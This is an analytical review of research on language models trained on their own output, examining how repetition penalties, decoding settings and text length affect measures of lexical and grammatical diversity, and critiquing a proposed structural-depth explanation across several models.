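The effect of a repetition penalty of 1.1 depends on the size of the score. Each point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so lowering a score from −30 to −33 makes the token about 20 times less likely relative to an unused token that started with the same score. A score of 10 becomes 9.1, which reduces the odds by a factor of only 2.5. *Mirostat* (2020) multiplied the negative scores of repeated words in its GPT-2 experiments and found that repetition tended to fall.

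The rule also treats a tedious phrase and the word "the" the same way, and a single earlier use triggers it. *Mirostat* warns that human writers constantly repeat common pronouns and conjunctions, so a good decoding method shouldn't aim for zero repetition of single words.

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured the effect with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They gave it the prompts for 2,000 human texts and generated a matching set under each of 37 decoding settings. Their main measure of vocabulary, MTLD, is the average number of words before the TTR of a stretch drops below 0.72. It was 95 for the human texts and 121 for plain sampling from the model. A penalty of 1.05 raised it to 428, and a penalty of 1.10 raised it to about 1,600. The last figure is an extrapolation, because the generated texts averaged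 only 419 tokens and many of them must never have contained enough repetition to reach the threshold.

The presence penalty is a setting that subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already occurred. *Beware of Words* (2024) reports that the lexical diversity of ChatGPT's answers varied roughly linearly with this penalty.

The human figure from Dubois and colleagues can also be compared with Liu's TTR. If human text falls to 0.72 after about 95 words, its TTR over 100 words should be near 72 per cent. GPT-2 scored 89.2 in generation 0, when the penalty was already in force, and 98.0 in generation 10. Taken literally, 98.0 means that only two words in every hundred repeated an earlier one, but ordinary English uses "the" more often than that. Liu's climate sentence has four repeats in its 40 words ("some", "the", "can" and "rapidly"), so no 100-word passage containing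 it could score above 96. Its words are also shorter than the average for its generation, at 5.25 letters against 6.15. Either the example is unusually readable for generation 10, or the software prepared the words in a way that raised the score, perhaps by leaving out common ones.

### From a decoding rule to a habit

The penalty was present in every generation, so by itself it would explain a high TTR more easily than a rising one. The rise could come from applying the penalty and then training on the output, generation after generation. Keskar and colleagues designed the penalty for use when a model generates text, and they did not apply it during training. In self-training, however, the penalised text becomes the next training set. The model learns from text with unnaturally few repeats, and the decoder then penalises the repeats that remain.

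This is an inference, and Liu's control doesn't test it, because the control model trained on human text every time and never on its own penalised output. None of Liu's three alternative decoding set-ups isolates the penalty either. But there is evidence that a penalty can affect later generations of a model. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model, OPT-125m, on its own continuations of Wikipedia articles, and tried a much stronger penalty of 2.0 to see whether repeated phrases were causing the collapse. The model avoided repeats by choosing worse continuations, and the models trained on those continuations performed even worse. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was double that in the original experiment.

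Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) provide the closest comparison in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They also trained GPT-2 on its own output, from generation 0 to generation 9, and list no repetition penalty among their settings. Their diversity score combines the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences within a text.

| GPT-2 decoding in Drayson and colleagues | Diversity, generation 0 | Diversity, generation 9 | Reading ease, generation 0 | Reading ease, generation 9 |
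|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 | 25.1 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 51.2 | 34.3 |
| Nucleus, 95% | 92.3 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 21.3 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 94.9 | 99.8 | 40.6 | −10.1 |

Liu used the first three settings together, at the same values, and added the penalty. Each of the three settings reduced diversity on its own, and there is no obvious reason why combining them should raise it. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the rise in TTR, although the comparison is imperfect because Drayson and colleagues measured word sequences and supplied a human-written opening for every text.

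The last two columns of the table support Liu's findings. Flesch reading ease, a score that drops when sentences become longer or words gain syllables, dropped for GPT-2 under all four settings. So a penalty isn't needed to explain the longer words and sentences in Liu's experiment. They may be peculiar to GPT-2, though. Drayson and colleagues found that reading ease rose under the first three settings with a newer small model, SmolLM2.

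An earlier paper, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict Liu on vocabulary more directly. It put the model OPT-350M through six rounds of self-training on news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. TTR fell in every round of all three tasks, and in stories it went from 0.84 to 0.61 per cent. The final figure can't be an average over single stories, because each was cut to 150 words, and even a story that repeated one word 150 times would have a TTR of 0.67 per cent. The researchers must have pooled the stories before counting. A pooled TTR falls when different texts share the same vocabulary, while Liu's 100-word version measures repetition inside a short stretch. A model could avoid repeating itself within each text and still write 3,000 texts that resemble one another.

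### Could the penalty also remove constructions?

If the penalty raised TTR, it may also have lowered some of the feature rates, because it applies to punctuation marks and grammatical words as well. Once a text contains a question mark or a pair of parentheses, the penalty makes another less likely. Passives need a form of "be" and often "by", and relative clauses need "who", "which" or "that". These words recur constantly in normal prose, so the penalty would apply to them for most of a text.

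The rule against reuse might also explain why regular past tenses rose 80 per cent in Liu's results while irregular ones fell 52 per cent. Irregular verbs include a few very common forms, such as "said", "went" and "took". Regular verbs are spread over thousands of words, so the rule works against the irregular ones.

The full stop is also a token, and nearly every text repeats it. If the repetition penalty makes the model end sentences later, average sentence length, tree depth and clauses per sentence will all increase. A single decoding setting would then raise several averages while making several constructions less frequent.

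Em-dashes don't fit this account, because they recur like the other marks but rose by 29 per cent. The penalty also doesn't obviously favour hedges or discourse markers. One could test the account by repeating the experiment with the penalty switched off (set to 1) and everything else unchanged. Liu reports that the full GPT-2 run takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, so this would take little computing time.

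### How reliable the counts are

The passive count is the least reliable. Liu estimates that the search for "be" and a verb in "-ed" catches only about 31 per cent of passives. If a text had 100 passives at generation 0, the search would find 31, and a 56 per cent fall would reduce those to about 14. If the 69 passives it missed stayed the same, the true decline would be only 17 per cent. The total would stay level if the missed passives increased by a quarter.

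It seems unlikely that the search itself produced the apparent decline in passives. Most of the passives it misses have irregular verbs, and irregular past tenses fell by half. If anything, a shift towards regular verbs should have made passives easier to find over the generations, which would hide part of the decline. So passives probably did decline, but the 56 per cent figure covers only regular ones.

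Liu checked the counting programs against human readers. Four annotators marked six of the harder features in 30 texts, agreed closely, and then extended the work to 178 texts from three models and from generations 0, 5 and 10. Across the seventeen features, 78 per cent of the items the programs flagged were correct, and the programs found 70 per cent of those present. A score combining the two measures fell only from 0.72 to 0.68 between generation 0 and generation 10. This is good evidence that errors in the programs did not create the general pattern. However, as Liu points out about averages, an average over seventeen features can still hide a change in one of them.

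The prompts make the decline in question marks hard to interpret. All 32 were openings of declarative sentences, and Liu notes that the texts drifted towards essay-like prose, which has fewer questions and exclamations than dialogue. Liu therefore treats the falls of 92 and 99 per cent as upper bounds. Part of the apparent loss of grammar may be a change of genre, similar to the differences between registers in human writing.

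### What the averages were made of

The declines in questions, parentheses and passives per token are too large for longer sentences to explain. They probably aren't counting errors, though the decoding settings and prompts may have caused part of them. An analyst who had only Liu's six averages would have missed these declines. The decline in relative clauses is less certain, because it could disappear with a different denominator and one rate in the control run changed by a similar amount.

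The rate of adverbial clauses per token did not change, the number of subordinate clauses per sentence rose by a third, and complement clauses may well have increased too. These results contradict Liu's broader claim that clause structure disappeared as the summary measures rose.

The word "paradox" is also misleading because it implies that the averages count the constructions that fell. Only clause embedding counts any of them, and it counts only some. Tree depth barely changes with most of the others. "The guests praised the cook" and "Did the guests praise the cook?" both have a depth of two, because "did" and the question mark attach directly to the verb. "The cook was praised by the guests" has a depth of three, but only two without "by the guests". Subjunctives are so rare, at about one in 4,000 tokens in Liu's separate sample, that halving them could not visibly change an average.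 A relative clause adds depth when it lies on the longest path, but so does any other nested clause or phrase.

TTR does not count constructions. Their loss may even raise it, because passives and relative clauses tend to repeat words the passage has already used, such as "was", "by" or "which".

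## Does grammatical depth explain which features decline?

To explain why some features decline under self-training while others grow, Liu proposed the Structural Depth Hypothesis, which holds that constructions decline faster the more layers of grammar they need. Depth predicts the order of change across five small models. In the larger ones, though, much of the pattern comes from a few surface markers that grow, and depth poorly predicts whether a particular construction will decline.

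### Depth and randomness

Liu defines a feature's structural depth as the smallest number of nested grammatical dependencies that a sentence needs in order to contain it. Unlike tree depth, which a parser measures in actual sentences, this is a label for a type of feature. Liu fixed the labels before measuring any change:

- Depth 0: discourse markers, hedges, em-dashes, exclamation marks
- Depth 1: regular past tense, opening conjunctions, coordination, quotation marks, colons, semicolons
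- Depth 2: question marks, parentheses, passives, irregular past tense, relative clauses, adverbial clauses
- Depth 3: subjunctives

The hypothesis then takes the form

change in φ per generation ≈ −α d φ + β σ φ

Here φ is the feature's rate relative to generation 0, d is its depth, and α and β are positive constants that differ between models. The first term makes deep features decay. The second makes features grow if they depend on random sampling, which σ measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu offers the equation as a rule of thumb and did not fit it to the trajectories.

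The argument for the first term is that a model writes one token at a time, so a construction of depth d needs d correct choices in a row. If each choice succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability p^d. This makes deep constructions rarer but doesn't make them decline, because a model that copied its training text faithfully would reproduce them at the same low rate. They decline only if the same loss occurs in every generation. With p = 0.95, features of depth 1, 2 and 3 would then keep about 60, 36 and 21 per cent of their original rates after ten generations.

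To estimate σ, Liu compared ordinary sampling with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token. Discourse markers occurred 1.60 times per 1,000 tokens in sampled GPT-2 text but 0.08 times in greedy text, which gives a σ of 0.95. The idea is that sampling keeps adding such features to the next training set, and the next model then writes even more of them.

The same comparison is awkward for the first term. GPT-2 wrote 13.2 passives per 1,000 tokens under greedy decoding and 5.6 under sampling. If a passive required a run of unlikely choices, a model that always takes the likeliest token should seldom write one. (Greedy text tends to loop, so a few repeated sentences may have inflated the count.)

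### The rival account: rare events die first

Most research on model collapse starts from frequency instead. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model trained on a finite sample cannot learn what the sample happens to leave out. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M tokens:

chance of absence = (1 − p)^M

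In the simplest version of Riis's model, each generation copies the word frequencies of the last one and nothing favours any word. A rare word's expected frequency then stays the same. The word disappears only because random fluctuations eventually take its actual frequency to zero.

Liu's features are too common to disappear this way. Each generation produced about 768,000 tokens. Subjunctives, the rarest feature with a published rate, occurred about 0.24 times per 1,000 tokens, or roughly 184 times per generation. The chance of losing them all in one generation is practically zero, and random variation would typically change their number by about 7 per cent. GPT-2's subjunctives fell by 62 per cent in two generations. Subjunctives may cluster in particular texts, which would make the variation larger, but hardly enough to explain that fall. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*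 (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise found that forgetting takes a long time in simple distributions when each generation has many samples.

Decoding settings can remove rare events much faster. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the loss to top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and low temperatures. Suppose a model has two ways to continue a sentence and produces one of them 5 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 reduces that to 3.7 per cent. If each new model learns the reduced rate exactly and is sampled at 0.9 again, the rate falls to about 0.02 per cent after ten rounds.

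In this example, the relevant quantity is how likely the choice is at the point where the model makes it, but Liu tested frequency per token across whole texts. The greedy comparison roughly suggests that the decoding version would have done no better. Under that version, passives should have increased because they are often GPT-2's most likely choice, and discourse markers should have decreased because they almost never are. Instead, passives decreased and discourse markers increased.

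### Results from five models

Liu compared the two accounts with rank correlations, which measure how closely two orderings agree. A positive value means deeper features decayed faster. The correlation for GPT-2 was 0.373, which is not statistically significant with seventeen features (p = 0.14). Liu therefore repeated the experiment on Meta's OPT-1.3B and on three sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research.

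| Model | Correlation with depth | p | Mean change, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.373 | 0.140 | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.609 | 0.010 | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.563 | 0.019 | – | – | – | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.498 | 0.042 | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.705 | 0.002 | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

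Pooling all five models gave correlations of 0.540 for depth and 0.225 for frequency. Pooling counts every feature five times, so it is more trustworthy to average each feature's decay over the models first, which gives 0.661 for depth (p = 0.004) and 0.083 for frequency. This is decent evidence that the depth labels carry some information about the order of change. The difference between the two pooled correlations fell just short of significance in Liu's direct test (p = 0.059).

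The frequency result in GPT-2 was −0.194, which Liu says has the wrong sign. But if positive values mean that deep features decay faster, a negative value for frequency means that rare features decay faster, as the rival account predicts. Among the eleven features with published rates, the rarer ones declined slightly more, which confirms this reading. The pooled value of +0.225 does go against the rival account.

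The table offers less support for the claim that deep features collapse. In the three Pythia models, the depth-2 features changed by an average of +25, +131 and −3 per cent. Question marks, which nearly disappeared from GPT-2's text, rose by 44 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. The ordering by depth holds mainly because the depth-0 markers increased so much.

Liu replies that parentheses, up 723 per cent, distort the Pythia-1.4B figure because the model had started producing forum-style text full of brackets. Without parentheses, the depth-2 mean is +12 per cent and the correlation rises to 0.680. Averaging percentage changes also exaggerates growth. If one feature doubles and another halves, the average change is +25 per cent, although the two changes cancel on the logarithmic scale used for the correlations. The depth-2 features in Pythia-410M may therefore not have grown in any useful sense, but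 they don't appear to have collapsed either. Liu accepts that the hypothesis describes a tendency across the panel and does not hold for every feature.

### The control and the reruns

When Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, the correlation with depth was 0.039. Liu calls the contrast with 0.373 unambiguous, but with only seventeen features, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.35).

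Three shorter reruns of the GPT-2 experiment, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator), gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18. Their average, 0.14, is closer to the control's correlation than to the main run's, which had already reached 0.420 by generation 6. Liu attributes the gap to variation between seeds, but one rerun used the same seed as the main run, so something else must have differed. Liu defends the result on the grounds that no rerun produced a negative correlation and that the pattern becomes reliable only when several models are pooled.

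That defence depends on the larger models, which had no human-text control. Such controls are feasible. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran them for both Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. After five generations of self-training, perplexity on human text was 2.13 times that of the control for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. This is good evidence that the synthetic text caused the damage in both. But they studied prediction and internal representations, not grammar, so their controls cannot replace the ones missing from Liu's test.

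### Why surface markers grow

The evidence supports the first term of the equation better than the second. Liu repeated the GPT-2 loop for five generations with unrestricted sampling, which draws from all tokens at their original probabilities. Depth-2 features fell by 26.5 per cent, while depth-0 and depth-1 features each fell by about 11 per cent. The larger fall at depth 2 supports a depth penalty. But if randomness makes surface markers grow, they should have grown under this setting, the most random one, and they shrank instead.

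With tighter sampling than in the main run, nearly every feature declined, including the surface markers. Liu reads this as confirmation, because less randomness means less growth, but that explanation can't also account for the unrestricted run. The growth of discourse markers and hedges seems to depend on the combination of settings in the main run, which also included the repetition penalty.

Exclamation marks also fit the equation poorly. They have a depth of 0 and never appeared in the greedy text, so their σ is 1 and the equation predicts strong growth, but they nearly vanished. Liu proposes that a feature needs a minimum starting rate before its growth can reinforce itself, and that exclamation marks, at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, began below it. Hedges began at 1.16 and grew, so the threshold would have to lie in the narrow gap between those rates, and the equation contains no threshold.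 The explanation looks fitted to the result. Liu calls exclamation marks the exception that proves the rule, and notes that dropping them raises GPT-2's correlation to 0.597.

### Disputed labels and drifting genres

Some of the depth labels are hard to defend. "She went" needs no more nesting than "She walked", yet irregular past tense has a depth of 2 and regular past tense a depth of 1. Liu justifies the difference by pointing out that irregular verbs in an annotated sample clustered in embedded clauses and at the ends of clauses. But depth is defined as the minimum structure a feature requires, and the sample shows only where the verbs happened to occur.

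Liu reports that moving irregular verbs to depth 1 leaves the pooled correlation highly significant, so their label matters little to that result. It matters more for the paired comparisons that Liu presents as the clearest evidence, in which regular past tense grew in GPT-2 and irregular past tense fell. If both have the same depth, the difference between them is not evidence about depth. The pattern is also inconsistent across models, since irregular past tense rose by 18 per cent in Pythia-1.4B.

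In another pair, Liu labels em-dashes depth 0 and parentheses depth 2, but "The cook — a Swede — left" and "The cook (a Swede) left" have the same grammar. The correlation between depth and the GPT-2 changes at generation 10 is about 0.38 with Liu's labels, and falls to about 0.26 if parentheses are given the same depth as dashes. In Pythia-1.4B, where parentheses increased sharply, the same correction would make the results fit the hypothesis better.

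GPT-2's drift towards essay-like prose is a more general problem, since it could lower a feature's rate regardless of its depth. Liu replies that the paired features come from the same essay-like text, that the pooled correlation rises to 0.567 when question and exclamation marks are excluded, and that the pattern also appears in models trained on other kinds of text. These replies don't remove the problem, because two features can occur in the same essay even if one is more closely tied to another genre, as past-tense verbs are to storytelling, and because every model began from the same kind of declarative prompt. Running the loop separately on fiction, dialogue and essays would be a better test.

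### Fifty constructions in larger models

The closest comparison on larger models favours frequency as the explanation. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tracked fifty constructions through ten generations of self-training in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with 50,000 passages generated in each generation. The study fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model each time, so changes to the model itself could not build up as they could in Liu's study, which kept training the same model.

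In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32 per cent of their original entropy, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. The logarithm of a construction's frequency correlated at 0.73 with the number of generations it survived. Rhetorical questions lasted until generation 3 and clefts, such as "It was the cook who left", until generation 4. Depth would predict much the same for these. Passives help distinguish the effect of frequency from that of depth, because they are fairly common but have a depth of 2 on Liu's scale. They lasted until generation 9, longer than almost any other construction.

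Irregular verbs give a cleaner comparison than Liu's pairs, since "wrung" and "went" differ in frequency but not in grammar. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that rare forms had become regular by generation 3, with "wrung" turning into "wringed", while "went" lasted until generation 10.

Part of the gap between rare and common constructions may come from the use of entropy. If each construction contributes −p log₂ p, halving a common construction's share reduces its contribution less than halving a rare one's. A construction that falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent of the total keeps 75 per cent of its contribution, while one that falls from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent keeps only 55 per cent. This effect is too small to explain a gap between 32 and 88, so the rare constructions probably did decline more.

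Sampling temperature also made a large difference. After ten generations, the entropy over all fifty constructions was 3.52 bits at a temperature of 1.0, 3.14 at 0.8 and 2.61 at 0.5. This fits Dohmatob and colleagues' argument that decoding settings cause much of the loss. Frequency still doesn't explain why discourse markers and hedges, which were rare in GPT-2's text, became more common in Liu's experiment.

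### Variety across texts and complexity within a text

Liu presents the results as evidence against "flattening", the idea that self-training makes language more uniform. But texts can become more alike even as their average complexity rises. If four sentences have tree depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a later model writes four sentences all of depth 6, the mean depth rises from 5 to 6 even though depth no longer varies.

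Guo, Shang and colleagues, whose falling TTRs came from pooled texts, also measured syntactic variety directly. They converted dependency trees into numerical form and averaged the distance between pairs. For stories, the score fell from 4.23 in the first round of self-training to 1.96 in the sixth, compared with 4.84 for human stories. For news summaries it fell from 1.65 to 0.82, but for scientific abstracts it rose from 3.80 to 4.94 and then fell to 4.10. Variety of meaning, which they measured in a similar way, fell slightly for summaries and abstracts and rose slightly for stories.

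These results don't conflict with Liu's finding that tree depth rose, because Liu never measured how much the texts differed from one another. The perplexity of Liu's GPT-2 on its own output did fall from 41.2 to 13.1, meaning the output became more predictable to the model. One would expect this if the texts were becoming more alike.

Like an average, a stable feature rate can hide a loss of variety within the feature. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) describes how the total for a rare category can hold steady or even grow under recursive training while its most typical members disappear. The almost unchanged rate of adverbial clauses in GPT-2 could hide a shift from many kinds of clause to a few.

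Variety can also shrink between model releases. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of language models with news articles from two periods. The newer models, which had been further trained to follow instructions, used a narrower range of constructions and words, while the range in human news writing stayed stable.

### Adding human text

Liu expects the depth pattern to persist when human text is mixed in, though at a different strength. Results from other experiments differ on how much human text helps. Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation and found that perplexity worsened only slightly. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a GPT model with 125 million parameters lost nearly all the variety in its word sequences when it trained only on its own text, but kept most of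 it when a modest amount of human text was added.

Guo, Shang and colleagues added fresh human stories in every round, about one for every four synthetic ones, but this barely slowed the loss of lexical and syntactic variety. Discarding the fifth of the synthetic stories that a grammar checker scored lowest made the loss worse, probably because such filters tend to keep conventional sentences. Guo, Wu and Yiu had better results with a filter that kept the 70 per cent of passages that scored best on question answering, consistency and summarisation. Construction entropy ended at 4.28 bits with this filter and 3.14 without it, even though they added no new human text.

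## Why studies disagree on whether chatbots use a more varied vocabulary

The self-training experiments compared models with their own earlier output. Studies that compare chatbots with human writers disagree about which has the more varied vocabulary. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies and found that researchers almost always report less lexical diversity in AI text than in human text, but several later studies report more.

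The survey covers 44 studies, but the agreement it reports rests on fewer results. It cites seven studies that found less diversity in AI text, an eighth that found more unique words in human text, and two that found the opposite. The range of models and prompts is also narrow, since 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the early free version of ChatGPT, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

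### Six measures of the same essays

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, make the most detailed case for the opposite view. They recruited 240 people online, half of them native speakers of English, with equal numbers at four levels of education from high school to doctorate. They asked each to write at least 250 words in answer to a question from an old English-language exam, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialising in one subject. Four ChatGPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini) answered the same question 30 times each.

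Kendro and colleagues reduced every word to its dictionary form and scored each essay on six dimensions of diversity:

- Volume is the number of words.
- Abundance is the number of different words.
- Variety is the windowed TTR over 50 words.
- Evenness is how equally the essay spreads its words over the different types.
- Disparity is the average number of words that share a meaning, according to a database of synonyms.
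- Dispersion is how often a word recurs within 20 words, so a low score means more diversity.

| Measure | Humans | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 273 | 468 | 543 | 350 | 501 |
| Abundance | 131 | 213 | 263 | 207 | 313 |
| Windowed TTR | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Evenness | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disparity | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
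| Dispersion (inverse) | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Plain TTR (abundance / volume) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the first two. By the paper's interpretation, the models as a group were more diverse than the humans on all six dimensions. The two newer models, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, were further from human writing than the two older ones. A classifier that used only the four dimensions unrelated to length correctly labelled 70 of 72 test essays as human or machine. The same dimensions could not distinguish between native and non-native speakers, or between education levels.

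These six results count as fewer than six separate confirmations. Volume is text length, and abundance rises with it. The difference in disparity is small, and its meaning is debatable, because words that share a meaning differ less from one another, so a higher score could equally indicate less diversity. The other three dimensions overlap, since a word that recurs within 20 words also counts as a repeat in a 50-word window. Together they show that ChatGPT repeated words less over short distances than these human writers did. That result is solid for this task, because windowed TTR varied by only about 0.04 between human writers, and o4-mini's average was 0.13 above theirs.

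The models rank differently depending on the dimension measured. GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest essays of the four and tied with GPT-3.5 for the fewest distinct words, yet its windowed TTR was higher than either older model's. GPT-4 wrote the longest essays and used 56 more distinct words than GPT-4.5, but tied for last on windowed TTR. The four models did not differ significantly on disparity. So GPT-4 has the richer vocabulary if "richer" means more distinct words in an answer, but GPT-4.5 does if it means less repetition.

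The choice of measure can reverse the comparison with humans. GPT-3.5 had a higher windowed TTR than the human writers (0.83 against 0.77) but a slightly lower plain TTR (0.46 against 0.48), because its essays were about 70 per cent longer. A study of GPT-3.5 that reported only plain TTR would have agreed with the majority of studies in the survey. Differences in text length could explain some of the older findings, but not any in which the AI texts were as short as the human ones.

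The human writers may also have been less careful than usual. They received a flat fee, and Kendro and colleagues suggest that some hurried. Their texts averaged 23 words over the required minimum. The journal version, *Do Large Language Models Produce Texts With "Human-Like" Lexical Diversity?* (2026), limits its conclusion to ChatGPT's answers to this one prompt.

### How much does length explain?

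Length matters even more in a comparison of peer reviews. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had twelve models review 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences. Human reviews averaged 155 words and had a TTR of 0.73. The models' averages ranged from 194 to 516 words, with TTRs from 0.57 to 0.70. They conclude that the models use a less diverse vocabulary, but TTR falls with length, so the models' longer reviews would have scored lower even with an equally varied vocabulary.

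A rough correction is to estimate the TTR of human reviewers if they had written as much as the models. Heaps' law makes TTR proportional to N^(−b) for a text of N words, so

expected human TTR = 0.73 × (155 / N)^b

The result depends on b:

| Length of review | b = 0.2 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 words | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 516 words | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Nobody has measured b for these reviews. The value of about 0.4 from very large collections is too high for texts this short. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (2018) reports vocabulary growth corresponding to a b of 0.25 in a Wikipedia collection, but the rarest words in that collection had been replaced with a placeholder. The human essays in Kendro and colleagues' study provide a closer estimate. Their TTR was 0.77 over 50 words and 0.48 over an average of 273, which gives a b of about 0.28.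 Essays and reviews may differ, but a value near 0.3 looks more plausible than 0.2.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest reviews, at 516 words. The lowest TTR of any model was 0.57, so Haiku's was at least that high. With b at 0.3, human reviewers would score about 0.51 at this length, and Haiku's vocabulary would be more varied than theirs. With b at 0.2, they would score 0.57, so Haiku might only match them, and with a still lower b it could score below them.

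GPT-5-mini also does well after the correction. Its TTR of 0.70 was the highest of the models, and its reviews averaged at least 194 words. Human reviewers would score no more than 0.70 at that length if b is at least 0.2.

Length alone does not explain Llama-3.3-70B's low TTR. Its reviews averaged 194 words and had a TTR of 0.57, far below the expected 0.68 to 0.70. Multiplying the averages gives about 111 different words per review, compared with about 113 in the shorter human reviews. Because Llama used slightly fewer different words in longer reviews, no reasonable value of b changes the result.

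The experiment's set-up may have lowered all the models' scores. Li, Xiong and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token almost every time. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which describes collections of machine-written English and Czech texts, compared temperatures of 0 and 1 using TTR over 100-word windows. The higher temperature gave equal or greater diversity in every case except DeepSeek's Czech. The review prompt also made the models sort their comments under fixed headings, which may encourage stock phrases.

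Differences in text length can also favour the machines. Zanotto and Aroyehun (2024), in *Human Variability vs. Machine Consistency*, compared human texts from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and a repository of scientific papers with the output of five models from the GPT-3.5 period. The human texts were longer, averaging 706 tokens against 187 to 412 for the models, and had more unique words but a lower TTR. Zanotto and Aroyehun conclude that humans have the richer vocabulary. But greater length alone would produce both results, so neither shows whose vocabulary is richer.

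For research papers, length explains little of the difference. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) built a system that writes whole machine-learning papers with two DeepSeek models, and compared its output with 100 human papers on matching topics. The TTR was 0.43 for the generated papers and 0.26 for the human ones. The generated papers were shorter, at 4,615 words against 5,548, but with b at 0.3, cutting the human papers to the same length would raise their TTR only to about 0.27.

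| Comparison | Words per human text | Words per model text | Higher plain TTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 155 | 194–516 | Humans |
| Exam essays, GPT-3.5 only | 273 | 468 | Humans, slightly |
| Web and scientific texts | 706 | 187–412 | Models |
| Research papers | 5,548 | 4,615 | Models |

In all four comparisons, the shorter texts have the higher TTR, so a plain TTR without text lengths is weak evidence of who has the larger vocabulary. The pattern isn't universal, though. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini wrote longer essays than the humans and still had a higher plain TTR.

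The gap between the research papers may instead exist because the DeepSeek system predicted plausible results rather than running experiments. A paper about real experiments has to keep naming the same methods and datasets, which lowers its TTR. The word counts may also include material other than prose. Sentences in the human papers averaged 11.8 words, which is very short for academic writing and suggests that the software counted fragments of formulas or tables as sentences. If the human papers had more of this material, the gap of 0.17 overstates the difference in vocabulary.

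### Newer models and different tasks

Several results suggest that newer chatbots use a more varied vocabulary than older ones. Kendro and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that older ChatGPT models often scored below human writers and newer ones above them. In Wen and Laporte's study of personal stories, GPT-3.5's vocabulary was less varied than the human writers' and GPT-4's was more varied. The essays in Kendro and colleagues' own study fit this trend only partly. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini scored above the two older models, but GPT-3.5 already had a higher windowed TTR than the humans, and GPT-4's was no higher than GPT-3.5's.

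*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found the opposite trend in news writing. The older models were more diverse than even *New York Times* journalists, and the newer ones were less diverse. But the two studies measured different things. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* counted "lexical types", which are detailed grammatical classes of words. One such class might contain verbs that need two complements, one of them a noun. A writer who varies "big" with "large" and "huge" adds two new words but may stay within a single lexical type.

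The distinction reversed the result for one set of texts. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues compared news articles with the output of older models, and Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey lists their work among the studies that found AI text less diverse. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* reanalysed the same material by lexical type. The human texts had an entropy of 4.727, and only Falcon scored lower, at 4.700. The other models used a wider range of word classes than the journalists.

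The meaning of "newer" also differs between the studies. Kendro and colleagues compared successive chatbots, all instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, the older models were base models, trained only to predict text, and the newer ones were instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning could therefore have reduced diversity, and later chatbots could have partly recovered it.

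Other evidence also suggests that base models can use an unusually varied vocabulary. *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023) compared the output of GPT-Neo, an early open base model, with the medical abstracts it was imitating. As the text got longer, the model's vocabulary grew faster than the humans', largely because of words that occurred only once. The gap narrowed in larger versions of the model. Some of those one-off words may have been errors or inventions, so a higher count of distinct words does not necessarily mean a better command of vocabulary.

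The prompts for the news texts differed too. The base models continued from a headline and the first three words of the article. The newer models were instructed to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* reports that the newer models tended to avoid names, dates and measurements. It attributes this to greater caution about factual errors, but the prompt could also explain it, because it gave the models only a headline to work from and asked for a short paragraph.

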